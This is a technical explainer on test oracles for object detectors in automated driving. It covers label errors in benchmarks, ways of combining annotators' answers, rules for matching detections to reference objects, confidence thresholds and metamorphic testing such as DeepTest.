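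Beyer and colleagues found signs of such learning. They collected candidate labels from several models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to judge. Five people assessed each candidate, answering "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure. The original labels scored 90.02% against the new ones. A model that reproduced the original labels perfectly would therefore score lower on the new ones than the network NoisyStudent-L2, which scored 88.38% on the original labels and 90.55% on the new ones.

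Models can score higher by exploiting a faulty oracle, as pictures of desktop computers show. These pictures usually also contain a monitor and a keyboard, so several labels are correct, but only one is recorded. A model that chose among the correct labels without bias would match the recorded one only 29.9% of the time, yet two of the best models matched it 71.1% of the time. They had learned the biases of the labelling procedure, which raised their scores without making them better at recognising objects.

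### Missing boxes in driving datasets

Annotators who draw boxes around objects can overlook one, whereas those who give each photograph a one-word label must always enter something. Overlooked objects are the most common error in detection datasets. Penquitt and colleagues relabelled 1,497 KITTI images whose original labels included 896 pedestrians. Counting only pedestrians who met KITTI's minimum height and were outside its "don't care" regions, they found 228 with no box and 156 with a badly placed one. Between 18% and 49% of pedestrians had a missing or badly placed box in the original labels, depending on how certain the annotators had to be and which regions and sizes counted. Three of the six researchers worked at Quality Match, a data-quality company with an obvious interest in the subject, but the team has published the new labels for others to check.

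When they tried cheaper ways of correcting labels, low-quality correction added more errors than it removed. The cheapest method, which asked eleven people the single question "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced several hundred new errors.

A year later, in a larger study, *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled images from KITTI, Cityscapes and two sets of everyday photographs, COCO and Pascal VOC. At least eleven people judged the class of each object. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes and 60% in KITTI. Objects labelled with the wrong class were rare. When experts checked the KITTI labels, they found that the new ones still missed 11.6% of the objects, compared with 41.5% for the originals.

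The researchers then scored the same detectors against both sets of labels, using average precision, a summary score in which 100 is perfect. On KITTI the results changed drastically:

| Detector | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8-L | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Grounding DINO, which looks for whatever classes a user names in words, moved from fourth place to first. It had probably been losing points for finding real objects that had no label. The other three had trained on KITTI's labels and had most likely learned to skip what its annotators skipped.

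The 50-point difference in scores reflects both corrected labels and a harder task, since the new labels also cover the "don't care" regions, so it doesn't mean the old scores were 50 points too high. Counting only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and that annotators were sure about reduces the number of missing boxes in KITTI from 22,710 to 961. A team whose car needs to react only to nearby people might reasonably prefer the original task. On the other three datasets, the scores changed much less and the ranking of the detectors stayed largely the same.

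### How far wrong labels can shift a score

Suppose a tester has 1,000 labelled images with one answer each, and the model's answer differs from the label on 40 of them. The measured accuracy is 96%. Now suppose that 30 of the labels are wrong, but nobody knows which.

In the best case for the model, all 30 wrong labels are among the 40 mismatches and the model gave the right answer each time, so only 10 mismatches are real errors. In the worst case, the model's output matched all 30 wrong labels, so the test missed 30 errors. All 40 mismatches are then real errors too, which makes 70 in total. The true accuracy is therefore between 93% and 99%.

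In general, with m mismatches and w wrong labels among n images, the number of true errors e satisfies

|m − w| ≤ e ≤ min(n, m + w)

The range is so wide because a wrong label can cause a false alarm when the model is right, or hide a failure when the model repeats the annotator's mistake.

Wrong labels can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose model A disagrees with the labels on 40 images and model B on 60. If A repeats all 30 wrong labels and B gets those images right, then A has 70 true errors and B has 30. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on mislabelled images, larger networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and matched the corrected labels less often. Correcting the labels did not change the overall ranking, but ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet if the share of mislabelled images had been 6% higher.

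If a model's output differs from the human label on 40 of 1,000 test images, many teams would recheck those 40 because they look like failures. If they found 12 wrong labels and the model was right on 10 of those images, they would report 30 errors instead of 40. But if the full set contains 30 wrong labels, the other 18 are among the 960 images where the model agreed with the label, so the model is wrong on all 18 and the true number of errors is 48. Rechecking only the mismatches can never make a model look worse, so a fair check also needs a random sample of the matches. A few wrong labels can distort the error count more when the model has fewer real failures.

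### What medicine does without a certain answer

Doctors have long had to evaluate tests for conditions that nobody can confirm with certainty. They compare the test results with a reference standard, which can be a biopsy or just the best available opinion. In one common method, experts on a panel each read the image independently and then vote. In another, called adjudication, experts who disagree review the case again and discuss it until they agree or a senior colleague decides.

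A majority vote and an adjudicated answer can differ considerably. *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2018) studied photographs of the retina, which diabetes can damage, and took the adjudicated answer of retinal specialists as the standard. A majority vote of ophthalmologists found only about 84% of the cases that the specialists graded as moderate or worse. Tiny, easily overlooked bulges in the blood vessels were the most common cause of disagreement. If a tester used the vote as the oracle, an algorithm that correctly found a case the vote had missed would be marked wrong.

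A vote also treats a careful reader and a careless one alike. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a statistical method that estimates how reliable each person is while it estimates the hidden truth. Let pₖ be the share of cases whose true class is k, and let πⱼ(k, a) be the probability that person j answers a when the truth is k. Then

P(truth is k, given the answers) ∝ pₖ × π₁(k, a₁) × π₂(k, a₂) × …

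Nobody knows these probabilities at the start, so the method estimates them in repeated rounds. It takes the majority votes as a first guess at the correct labels, counts how often each person disagrees with that guess, and uses the counts to calculate new probabilities for every case. It then repeats the counting and calculation with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method estimates that Anna is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Carl each 60%, on a question where "yes" and "no" are equally common. Anna says "yes" and the other two say "no", so the majority answer is "no". The weight for "yes" is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076, and for "no" it is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.076/0.085, or about 89%.

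Beyer and colleagues used this method to combine their five answers per label. They found that majority voting also worked well, but not as well. Judged against an expert panel's labels, 90.8% of the labels that majority voting kept were correct, but it kept only 71.8% of the correct labels.

In 2004, Warfield, Zou and Wells applied the same idea to outlines, pixel by pixel, in a method called STAPLE. Given several doctors' outlines of a tumour, it estimates the probability that each pixel belongs to the tumour. For each doctor, it also estimates the share of tumour pixels inside their outline and the share of healthy pixels outside it.

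Both methods depend on people making their mistakes independently once the truth is fixed. This is doubtful for the child behind the van. If she is hard to see, all the annotators may miss her for the same reason. Because the methods detect errors through disagreement, they will then rate the annotators as reliable and return the label that nobody is there.

### Keeping the spread of answers

Majority voting works well against careless mistakes. If five people each answer correctly 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 99% of the time. When the image is unclear, though, voting discards the annotators' most useful finding, which is how much they disagree. A shape that six out of eleven people call a pedestrian gets the same label as one that all eleven do.

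The alternative is to record the share of people who chose each label, which machine-learning researchers call a soft label. A tester can use it to build an oracle that gives no verdict when people disagree too much. For instance, a pedestrian detector must report an object that at least nine of eleven people call a pedestrian and must not report one that two or fewer do, while anything in between gets no verdict. A team that fears missing a person more than braking needlessly could require a detection at six votes, or at four.

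Soft labels are also better for testing confidence. If six of eleven people see a pedestrian and the detector reports one with a confidence of 0.94, the two differ by about 0.4. With a majority label, the difference would appear to be only 0.06. Penquitt and colleagues (2026) compared six detectors with people on COCO using soft labels. Even for correctly located objects, the gap was about 25 percentage points for the best detector and larger for the other five. The size of the gap did not correlate with average precision, so a team that looks only at average precision would not notice that its detector is overconfident.

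The spread of answers is informative only if it comes from the image and not from the annotation procedure. People tend to confirm whatever class the annotation tool suggests. For kitchen objects in COCO, the suggested class got 16.8 percentage points more support than it did from people who saw no suggestion, and a statistical correction reduced this gap to 7.2 points. It also takes many answers to distinguish an object that 50% of people would call a pedestrian from one that 70% would. In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval around such a share was on average 0.41 wide with eleven answers and still 0.24 wide with about 48.

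### Labels from a simulator

Because a simulator records the position of everything it draws, its labels contain almost no slips. It can also measure what a human annotator has to guess, such as how much of an object is hidden. If the child covers 1,000 pixels when drawn without the van and 400 of them remain visible when the van is added, the van hides exactly 60% of her.

Someone still has to write the labelling instructions. The simulator records the position of a child who is completely hidden behind the van, so carelessly written software would put a box there, and every detector would fail the test for missing her. KITTI has the same fault. Some of the wrong annotations reported in *AutoVDC* are boxes around objects that are barely visible in the camera image, although they may well be present in the dataset's 3D measurements. The developers also have to decide how much of a person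 must be visible before she counts, and which class a mannequin belongs to.

The harder problem is that the labels are exact only for the synthetic scene. A detector may miss a simulated pedestrian because her coat looks artificial, and the failed test would then be a false alarm about its performance on real streets. Or it may find every simulated pedestrian because the simulator has only a few dozen body shapes, all cleanly drawn, and could still miss people on real streets.

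A detector can fail equally often on real and simulated images but on different scenes. Suppose a team rebuilds 200 real scenes in a simulator, and the detector misses someone in 20 of the real images and 20 of the simulated ones. Both failure rates are 10%. If only two scenes appear in both groups, the overlap is what chance would produce (200 × 0.1 × 0.1), and a failure in the simulator does not help predict which real scenes the detector will fail on. To measure the overlap, the team needs people to label the 200 real images.

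## Deciding when a detection counts as correct

An oracle built from labels passes an output that matches its label, but a detector almost never returns exactly the coordinates that an annotator recorded. Suppose the reference box around one of the adults at the crossing is 50 pixels wide and 150 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels further right. The boxes share 40 × 150 pixels and together cover 60 × 150, so their IoU is 0.67. A shift of 20 pixels lowers it to 30/70, or 0.43. Somebody has to decide whether either box counts as finding the adult, so the oracle needs a procedure for pairing detections with reference objects as well as a list of those objects.

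The procedure produces three counts:

- A true positive is a detection paired with a reference object.
- A false positive is a detection without a partner.
- A false negative is a reference object without a partner.

At the crossing, the detector found both adults, reported a litter bin and missed the child, which makes two true positives, one false positive and one false negative. Precision, the share of detections that match a reference object, is TP/(TP + FP) = 2/3. Recall, the share of reference objects that have a matching detection, is TP/(TP + FN), which is also 2/3. Nobody can count true negatives, because a list of objects has no entries for empty places.

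Engineers in automated driving use the terms true positive (TP), false positive (FP) and false negative (FN) every day, but Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, found no published way to fully define how a given test counts them. The checklist covers a car's whole perception subsystem, including its sensors. It lists the decisions testers need to make and leaves those decisions to them.

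### Which objects to compare

The reference system and the car may not detect the same objects. A drone above a junction can detect a pedestrian whom a building hides from the car's sensors. Conversely, if people label only the camera and lidar recordings but the car also has a long-range radar, the radar may detect a real cyclist whom nobody labelled, and the test will count the detection as a false positive. Whether the hidden pedestrian should count as a miss depends on the purpose of the test. Counting her would be unfair to a team testing only its software, but a team that also wants to know the limits of its sensors may want to count her.

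A test can miss errors when its labels come from the car's own recordings. If heavy rain hides a person from the camera, that person may be missing from both the labels and the detections, and the test will show no error. Hoss argues that finding hardware faults requires a reference system with better sensors than the car's.

Occlusion needs its own rule. Suppose a truck hides a cyclist from the car but not from the drone. The test could still require the car to report the cyclist, since its sensors may have detected him before the truck got in the way, or its radar beams may pass under the truck. Or the test could ignore him, because the car's planning software already allows for somebody being behind any large obstacle. Hoss gives both arguments without choosing between them.

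Testers also exclude areas they consider irrelevant, for example everything more than 20 metres from a road. This is risky, because a pedestrian in an excluded area may be running towards the junction. If testers only delete the people in that area from the reference list, a correct detection of one of them counts as a false positive. *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) avoids this by ignoring any unmatched detection that has at least half its area inside an excluded region. However, a detector could then fill such a region with boxes without lowering its score.

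Before comparing positions, testers have to convert both lists to the same coordinates. Small errors in a sensor's estimated direction cause large position errors for distant objects. If the direction is wrong by one degree, the calculated position of an object 50 metres away shifts sideways by almost 90 centimetres.

### The 12-metre truck

Testers commonly measure how well two boxes agree by their IoU or by the distance between their centres on the ground. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a widely used driving dataset, uses centre distance because people and bicycles take up so little ground that a small position error can reduce the IoU to zero. If a pedestrian occupies a square half a metre wide and the system places her 60 centimetres too far to the left, the boxes don't overlap and the IoU is zero, just as it would be if the error were 60 metres.

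Both measures can go wrong with long vehicles. Suppose an automated car is following a truck 12 metres long. The reference box covers the whole truck, but the car's sensors mostly see its back, and the perception system draws a box of the right width and height around the rear 4 metres only. With w for the width, and viewed from above,

IoU = 4w / 12w = 1/3

The centre of the reference box is 6 metres from the truck's rear bumper and the centre of the detected box is 2 metres from it, so the centres are 4 metres apart. The boxes don't match under either common threshold, an IoU of at least 0.5 or a centre distance of at most 2 metres. The test therefore counts both a false positive (a detected truck that isn't there) and a false negative (a real truck that was missed). Yet the detected box shows exactly where the rear of the truck is, which is the part the car might hit. Hoss describes a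 similar truck but gives no measurements.

A looser threshold would accept the truck, but if testers allow 5 metres for every object, a false detection in the middle of the road can count as finding a pedestrian on the pavement. *WildDet3D* (2026), a study of 3D detection, scales the permitted distance to the object's size, which would be stricter for pedestrians than for trucks.

*Contour Errors* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure that concentrates on the side facing the car. In a view from above, it takes the three corners of each box nearest the car, finds how far each corner lies from the other box, and keeps the largest distance. For trucks, the paper accepts a match up to 4 metres. One of its two motivating cases is a vehicle with only its rear visible, but the 12-metre truck would still fail under this formula. Its three nearest corners are the two at the rear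 and one at the front, and the front corner is 8 metres from the detected box. Using only the two rear corners would give an error of zero, but the paper uses three because two corners on the same edge can't show whether a box is pointing the wrong way.

A wrong class can also prevent a match. The nuScenes evaluation matches a detection only to an object of the same class, so if the detector draws a perfect box around a woman pushing a bicycle but labels her a cyclist, the evaluation counts one false positive and one false negative. Another oracle could count a true positive with the wrong class, which seems more accurate for a car that only needs to brake.

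### Pairing one list with another

Even with a distance measure and a threshold, there can be many ways to pair detections with people in a crowd. Suppose two pedestrians stand at 0 and 1.5 metres along a line. The detector reports one person at 0.8 metres with confidence 0.9 and another at 3.0 metres with confidence 0.6. The threshold is 2 metres.

A greedy procedure starts with the most confident detection and pairs it with the nearest pedestrian. The detection at 0.8 is slightly closer to the pedestrian at 1.5 than to the one at 0, so the procedure pairs those two. The detection at 3.0 is too far from the remaining pedestrian, which leaves one true positive, one false positive and one false negative. An optimal procedure, such as the Hungarian algorithm, chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total distance. It pairs 0.8 with 0 and 3.0 with 1.5, which gives two true positives and no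 errors.

Nguyen, Rezatofighi and colleagues (2020), in *How Trustworthy are Performance Evaluations for Basic Vision Tasks?*, give a similar example and prefer the optimal pairing. That is sensible if both detections came from the two pedestrians. If the one at 3.0 was a reflection, the greedy procedure was right by chance, and the two lists don't contain enough information to tell which is the case. *AegisBench* (2026), a test of person detectors for aerial search and rescue, still uses greedy matching for all three of its detector designs.

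Most procedures match detections to reference objects one to one, so if a detector draws a single box around two children holding hands, one child counts as missed. An oracle that lets one detection match several reference objects would report no error. The single box is enough for a car that only has to brake, but a car that has to predict where each child will run needs two.

### Matching over time

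A car travelling at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If its recorded position is a tenth of a second out of date, the timing error alone is most of what a 2-metre threshold allows. Testers usually estimate where each reference object was at the moment of the detection by interpolating between its recorded positions, but this doesn't work before the first recorded position or after the last.

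Many systems also track objects, giving each one an identity that it keeps from frame to frame. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for ten frames. The system reports her in frames 3 to 6, loses her in frame 7, and reports her as a new person in frames 8 to 10. All of its boxes are accurate. The result depends on the rule:

| Rule | True positives | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
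| Compare each frame separately | 7 frames | 0 | 3 frames |
| The same, but forgive a single missed frame in mid-track | 7 frames | 0 | 2 frames |
| Compare whole tracks, one partner each | 1 track | 1 track | 0 |
| Compare whole tracks, allowing several detected tracks per person | 2 tracks | 0 | 0 |

Some methods add a separate error when the identity changes. Hoss thinks it can be reasonable to forgive a single missed frame if the sensor records frames so quickly that the gap doesn't affect driving. The two missed frames at the start are harder to judge, because the system may have overlooked the pedestrian, or it may have detected her at once and needed two frames to finish the calculation. A tester who wants to count only what the rest of the car could have used has to compare when the results came out, not when the camera took the pictures.

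### The confidence threshold

At the crossing, the detector gave the two adults confidences of 0.94 and 0.88 and the litter bin 0.41. A confidence threshold of 0.5 removes the bin from the list of detections and raises precision from 2/3 to 1. A threshold of 0.9 also removes one of the adults, which lowers recall from 2/3 to 1/3.

Benchmarks often avoid the choice by trying every threshold. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a series of pairs of recall r and precision p(r), and average precision is the area under that curve:

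AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

In the crossing example, precision is 1 until recall reaches 2/3. Recall goes no higher because the detector misses the child at every threshold, so the area under the precision-recall curve is 2/3. The false detection of the litter bin does not lower this score because its confidence is lower than that of both adults, but a car that acted on detections above 0.4 would brake for it.

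A car's detector has to run at some confidence threshold, but average precision doesn't show which one to choose, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out. Average precision depends only on the order of the confidences, so dividing them all by 100 leaves it unchanged. Some recent work therefore reports results at a fixed threshold as well. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) gives the three counts for detections with a confidence of at least 0.3 and a partner within 2 metres. *AegisBench* picks one threshold per model and dataset on clean images and keeps it for all 28 test conditions, because an operator can't retune the detector during a mission.

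### Two working oracles compared

Hoss applies the checklist to two real tests. The first is the nuScenes tracking evaluation, which ranks the programs that research teams submit to a public leaderboard. The second, which Hoss helped carry out, was meant to model how the objects reported by one lidar differ from the real ones. In that test, a car stood on a sidewalk beside an urban junction while a drone hovered overhead.

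| Choice | nuScenes tracking | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Reference objects | People label recordings from the car's own sensors | Software extracts vehicles from the drone's video |
| Occlusion | Follows from sensor positions and labelling instructions | The team removed every time step in which a detected object was even slightly hidden |
| Area | Up to 40–50 metres, depending on class; no bikes in bike racks | Roads near the junction; no sidewalks |
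| Distance | Centres within 2 metres, same class | Average centre distance over a whole track below 1.5 metres, cars only |
| Partners | One to one | Several lidar tracks can match one reference track |
| Timing | Two frames per second | 25 frames per second, synchronised afterwards |
| Missed frames | False negatives | Not counted |
| Confidence | Average over 40 levels of recall | No threshold |

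The two procedures can score the same mistake differently. If a system consistently places a car 1.8 metres from its true position, nuScenes counts a true positive and the drone test finds no match. If the system fails to detect a car for two seconds, nuScenes counts several false negatives and the drone test counts none.

These differences mostly suit the two purposes. Someone who wants to know how precisely a lidar locates cars needs clean pairs, and partly hidden cars would add error to the measurement. But the results don't show how often the lidar misses a car, let alone a pedestrian. Readers of the original drone study could easily have thought its results showed how often the lidar misses cars, because the study didn't mention that the team had removed the partly hidden ones. Hoss marks the removal and five other details in the table as previously unpublished.

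### How far scores and rankings move

An unchanged model can score very differently from one evaluation to another, as a recent example from outside driving shows. *Latent Commonality Expectation-Maximisation for Box-supervised Tree Crown Instance Segmentation* (2026) rescored a publicly released program that outlines trees in aerial images. Its makers had published a score of 0.432, and the new protocol gave 0.626. The paper attributes the difference to the protocol. Because the protocol departs from the usual defaults in several settings, one can't tell how much each setting contributed.

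Kaul and colleagues isolated the matching rule. They took the output of one fixed tracker on nuScenes and scored it under seven rules. For cars, three of them gave these results:

| Rule | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Tracking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU in 3D of at least 0.5 | 26,214 | 2,499 | 32,103 | 0.633 |
| Contour error of at most 2.5 metres | 27,307 | 1,406 | 31,010 | 0.654 |
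| Centre distance of at most 2 metres | 27,534 | 1,179 | 30,783 | 0.664 |

Switching from IoU to centre distance removes more than half of the false positives but only 4% of the false negatives, so the change would matter much more to a team concerned with needless braking than to one concerned with missed cars. These counts come from a single confidence threshold, at which the tracker found only about half the cars. The tracking score, which runs from 0 to 1, averages over many thresholds and combines the quality of the detections with how well the tracker keeps identities apart.

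The choice of rule mattered less for nearby cars. Within 10 metres, the strictest and most lenient of the seven rules differed by 34 matches out of 5,541 cars, compared with 435 out of 15,043 between 20 and 30 metres.

Kaul and colleagues also report that an IoU threshold of 0.7 rejects 75% of the pedestrian matches that their own measure accepts. That figure probably exaggerates the problem in practice, because 0.7 is the usual threshold for cars, and KITTI uses 0.5 for pedestrians. Kaul and colleagues also chose their own thresholds, within a cap, to maximise the tracking score. They note that a higher score may only mean that the rule is more lenient. For example, centre distance has the highest score in the table, but it would accept a car pointing 90 degrees in the wrong direction.

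A change of rule can reverse a comparison between kinds of sensor. Cameras judge direction well and distance badly, so a camera-based system may place a pedestrian in the right direction but several metres too far away. *LET-3D-AP* (2022), a study connected with the automated-driving company Waymo, allows an error along the line of sight of up to 10% of the distance, or 5 metres for someone 50 metres away. The average precision for pedestrians changed as follows:

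| Scoring rule | BEVFormer (cameras) | PointPillars (lidar) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IoU in 3D | 22.3 | 58.3 |
| Depth errors up to 10% forgiven | 71.1 | 62.7 |
| Depth errors up to 10% accepted, but with a penalty | 53.2 | 61.0 |

The camera system scores far below the lidar detector under the ordinary rule, above it when the test allows for depth errors, and below it again when the test penalises them. A stronger lidar detector, SWFormer, scored above 85 under all three rules, so the reversal doesn't hold for lidar in general. The camera system's low score of 22.3 is still misleading, because a reader could take it to mean that the system misses most pedestrians, when it often finds them but misjudges their distance. Whether an error of 5 metres is tolerable depends on how the rest of the car uses the position.

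Nguyen and colleagues ranked established detectors on COCO photographs at different IoU thresholds. The ranking was fairly stable at low thresholds but changed more and more often from about 0.6 upwards. To see why the ranking can change, suppose a picture contains five people. Detector A finds four with an IoU of 0.8 each, B finds four with 0.55, C finds one with an IoU of 1, and D finds all five with 0.3. A and B tie at the usual threshold of 0.5, but C is the best of the four just above 0.8, and D is the best just below 0.3.

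The ranking on nuScenes changed with the rule too. When *nuScenes* scored bicycles by IoU, several methods got an average precision of zero, so they couldn't be ranked against each other. A camera-based method beat both lidar-based ones when the score used centre distance. The choice seems to matter less for large objects. *3D-MOOD* (2025) found that IoU and centre distance gave consistent results for cars, but not for small objects such as sinks or thin ones such as wall pictures.

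### Whether the counts can be objective

In the first version of the paper, Hoss argues that true positives, false positives and false negatives cannot be defined objectively, because that would require an objective definition of the whole oracle, including the labels. Labels depend on human judgement or on software that people trained. Because nobody can write a full specification of "pedestrian", nobody can fully specify the oracle for a pedestrian detector. Some of the hardware is also impossible to describe exactly, since nobody can state a sensor's field of view to the millimetre. The second version omits this argument and concludes that testers can minimise the ambiguity.

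The two versions are compatible if "objective" has two meanings. In one, a procedure is objective if anyone who follows it gets the same counts. Matching can fully meet that standard, because a computer that applies a 2-metre threshold and the Hungarian algorithm to the same two lists will return the same pairs every time. Labelling can't, because two careful annotators can follow the same instructions and draw different boxes. Even the detailed nuScenes instructions tell annotators to use their "best judgment" about the boxes.

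Matching is not objective in a stronger sense, that of being the only right procedure, since nobody can show that a threshold of 2 metres is correct and one of 1.5 metres is wrong. Kaul and colleagues concede the same about their own thresholds.

A team can solve most of the problem with matching by publishing its detections, reference objects and matching rule, because a reader who prefers a threshold of 1.5 metres can then recalculate the counts. The team has to describe the rule very exactly. *From Formulas to Protocols* (2026), a study of scores for image segmentation, lists details that papers often leave out, such as whether a result must exceed a threshold or only reach it. The nuScenes detection score, for example, averages over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and the truck's centres are exactly 4 metres apart. At the last threshold, the car found the truck only if the rule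 is "at most 4 metres" rather than "less than 4 metres".

A team that discloses its scoring rule could still have tried ten rules and published the one that gives its detector the best score. The tree-crown study used a simple protection against this by fixing its scoring configuration before running the programs it wanted to compare. This works only if readers can check the order of events or trust the team.

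Nguyen and colleagues suggest a way to make the choice of rule less arbitrary. They took simulated boxes, disturbed them by known and increasing amounts to create 20 imaginary detectors, and checked whether each scoring method ranked the detectors from least to most disturbed. A score based on precision and recall at an IoU of 0.5 put about 10% of the pairs of detectors in the wrong order. Averaging that score over nearly the whole range of thresholds reduced the errors to about 2%. So did a measure called OSPA, which needs no threshold. It finds the best one-to-one pairing, adds 1 − IoU for each pair and 1 for each object without a partner, and divides by the size of the longer list. In the example with five people, and assuming no extra detections, the results are

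- A: (4 × 0.2 + 1)/5 = 0.36
- B: (4 × 0.45 + 1)/5 = 0.56
- C: (0 + 4)/5 = 0.80
- D: (5 × 0.7)/5 = 0.70

Lower is better, so A comes first and C last, which most people would probably accept. But the researchers decided how quickly the simulated errors should grow, and another team might rank a missed person as far worse than a badly drawn box. OSPA also gives only one distance for the whole picture, so the tester can't use it to check whether the detector found the child.

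Disclosure helps less with labels. Publishing the instructions tells readers what the annotators were supposed to do, but not how they decided doubtful cases. If the team also publishes each annotator's answers, readers can at least calculate how much the counts change when a doubtful shape at the end of the street is labelled a pedestrian. This gives a range of possible counts, but the labels still depend on judgement. As Hoss notes, metrics that skip the matching step and measure how an error changes the car's planned path have the same problem, because they still need reference objects.

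Hoss concludes that these counts can support a safety argument only if the team has clearly defined how it obtained them, and warns that even then they may not be enough. A clearly defined oracle can leave out people who matter, as the drone test did by excluding sidewalks. A rule that compares only positions also counts a true positive when the car places a running child correctly but estimates that she is standing still.

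## Testing relations between outputs when the right output is unknown

Counting hits and misses requires reference objects, which somebody has to supply for every new image. A tester without them can still run the detector on the image and on an altered copy, then compare the two outputs. For many alterations, the tester knows how the output should change even if nobody has recorded the correct output.

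Software testers call this metamorphic testing. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu introduced it in a technical report in 1998. A metamorphic test consists of

- a source input x,
- a transformation T,
- a follow-up input x′ = T(x), and
- a relation R between the outputs f(x) and f(x′) that every correct program satisfies.

The pair passes if R holds and fails if it doesn't.

A routine that computes sines can be tested with the identity sin(π − x) = sin x. Suppose the programmer used only the first three terms of the sine series, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120. For x = 1.234 the routine returns 0.945, and the tester doesn't know whether that is right. For the follow-up input, π − 1.234 (about 1.908), it returns 0.961. The two outputs should be equal, so with a tolerance of 0.001 the pair fails. At least one output must be wrong, although the test doesn't show which. (The true value is 0.944, so the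 follow-up output is much further off.) A pass wouldn't prove the routine correct, since a faulty routine that computes sin 3x instead of sin x also passes.

The relation can be something other than equality. If someone searches a booking site for hotels in Sydney and then adds a price limit, the new results should be a subset of the old ones, and a tester can check this without knowing how many hotels Sydney has.

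Christian Murphy and colleagues applied the idea to machine-learning programs in 2008, and from 2009 Xiaoyuan Xie and colleagues developed relations for classifiers whose training data, test data or both had changed. For instance, some programs give a new example the class of the most similar training example. Shuffling the training examples should not change such a program's answers, except when there are ties, so any other change means the code has a bug. This relation would be useless for most neural networks, because the order of the examples affects the trained weights.

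### Mirroring a street scene

Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, distinguish two kinds of relation for perception:

- Invariance: f(T(x)) = f(x). The output stays the same.
- Equivariance: f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)). The output changes in a corresponding way, which T′ describes.

Adding 2π to an angle leaves its sine unchanged, so the sine is invariant under that change. It is equivariant when the angle changes sign, because the sine changes sign too. A detector's output can have both properties. When a tester shifts an image, the boxes' positions are equivariant, while their sizes and classes are invariant. Hu and colleagues also require that no detection appears or disappears, so the tester has to leave out anyone the shift pushes over the edge of the image.

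Suppose an image is 640 pixels wide and the detector draws a box around a pedestrian from x = 100 to x = 180. Mirroring the image moves each point from x to 640 − x, so the box's left edge becomes a right edge at 540 and its right edge becomes a left edge at 460. The detector must therefore return a box from 460 to 540 on the mirrored image, with the same top, bottom and class.

A real detector will be a few pixels off. If it returns a box from 455 to 537, the two boxes share 77 pixels of width and together cover 85, which gives an IoU of 0.91 if their heights agree. It would pass a test that requires at least 0.8. The tolerance also allows for a common mistake in the test program, confusing edges that run from 0 to 640 with pixels numbered from 0 to 639.

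This test needs no label and takes one extra run of the detector, so a team can apply it to every frame that a fleet records. But when a pair fails, the mistake may be in the original output. Hu and colleagues added noise to a street image, so faint that it counted as invisible on a standard measure of image quality, and ran the detector YOLO v4 on both versions. In the noisy version, the detector misidentified a sign as a traffic light, but it also found a real car that it had missed in the clean version.

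Whether a relation is valid depends on the task as much as on the transformation. The same mirror test is wrong for a component that reads road signs. A mirrored "turn left" arrow is a "turn right" arrow, so a component that reads it correctly would fail a test that requires the same class. For arrows, the tester can repair the relation by swapping left and right in the expected output. Mirrored speed limit signs have to be left out because their digits are back to front and have no correct reading. For steering, a mirrored left-hand bend is a right-hand bend, so the steering angle should change its sign. But mirroring also moves the oncoming traffic to the other side of the road, and the training data for a network trained in one country may not include such scenes.

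### Fog, rain and snow for steering networks

Three studies from 2017 to 2019 applied metamorphic testing to driving and object detection on a large scale. The networks they tested are long out of date, so the studies' counts are no guide to current detectors, but testers still face the same choices about relations and tolerances.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that placed second, third and sixth in a contest run by Udacity, an online school. Each network receives images from a car's front camera and returns a steering angle. The researchers altered recorded images in nine ways, including changing the brightness or contrast, blurring, shifting or rotating the image, and adding fog or rain with Photoshop filters. The basic relation was that the steering angle should stay the same.

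Exact equality would produce many false alarms, since a car can safely tolerate small differences in steering. Tian and colleagues therefore allowed some error:

(θ̂ − θ′)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ′ is the network's angle for the altered image, θ̂ is the human label for the original image, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original images. The tester chooses λ. The test still requires a human label for each source image, which the tester reuses for all the altered copies of that image.

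The formula also lets a less accurate network differ more from the human's angle and still pass. The networks' angles are on a scale where 1 stands for 25 degrees. With λ = 5, the Rambo network, which had a mean squared error of 0.05, could be up to 12.5 degrees away. Epoch, with an error of 0.10, could be almost 18 degrees away.

The number of failures depends heavily on λ. These are the totals for the three networks:

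| λ | Fog | Rain | Simple changes (brightness, blur, rotation and so on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 23,391 |
| 5 | 4,448 | 741 | 330 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 | 3 |

At λ = 5, the total was 6,339 failures, including 820 from a search that combined several changes. Rambo produced 4,112 of the 4,448 fog failures, and the network Chauffeur produced 650 of the 741 rain failures, so the weaknesses were quite specific to each network.

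Tian and colleagues filtered the simple changes further, counting failures only at settings where a network's average error stayed close to its error on the original images. They wanted to exclude changes that alter the correct steering angle, such as a rotation by 30 degrees. But the filter would also exclude a change that leaves the correct angle unchanged and makes the network fail on almost every image, which is the kind of fault a tester would most like to know about.

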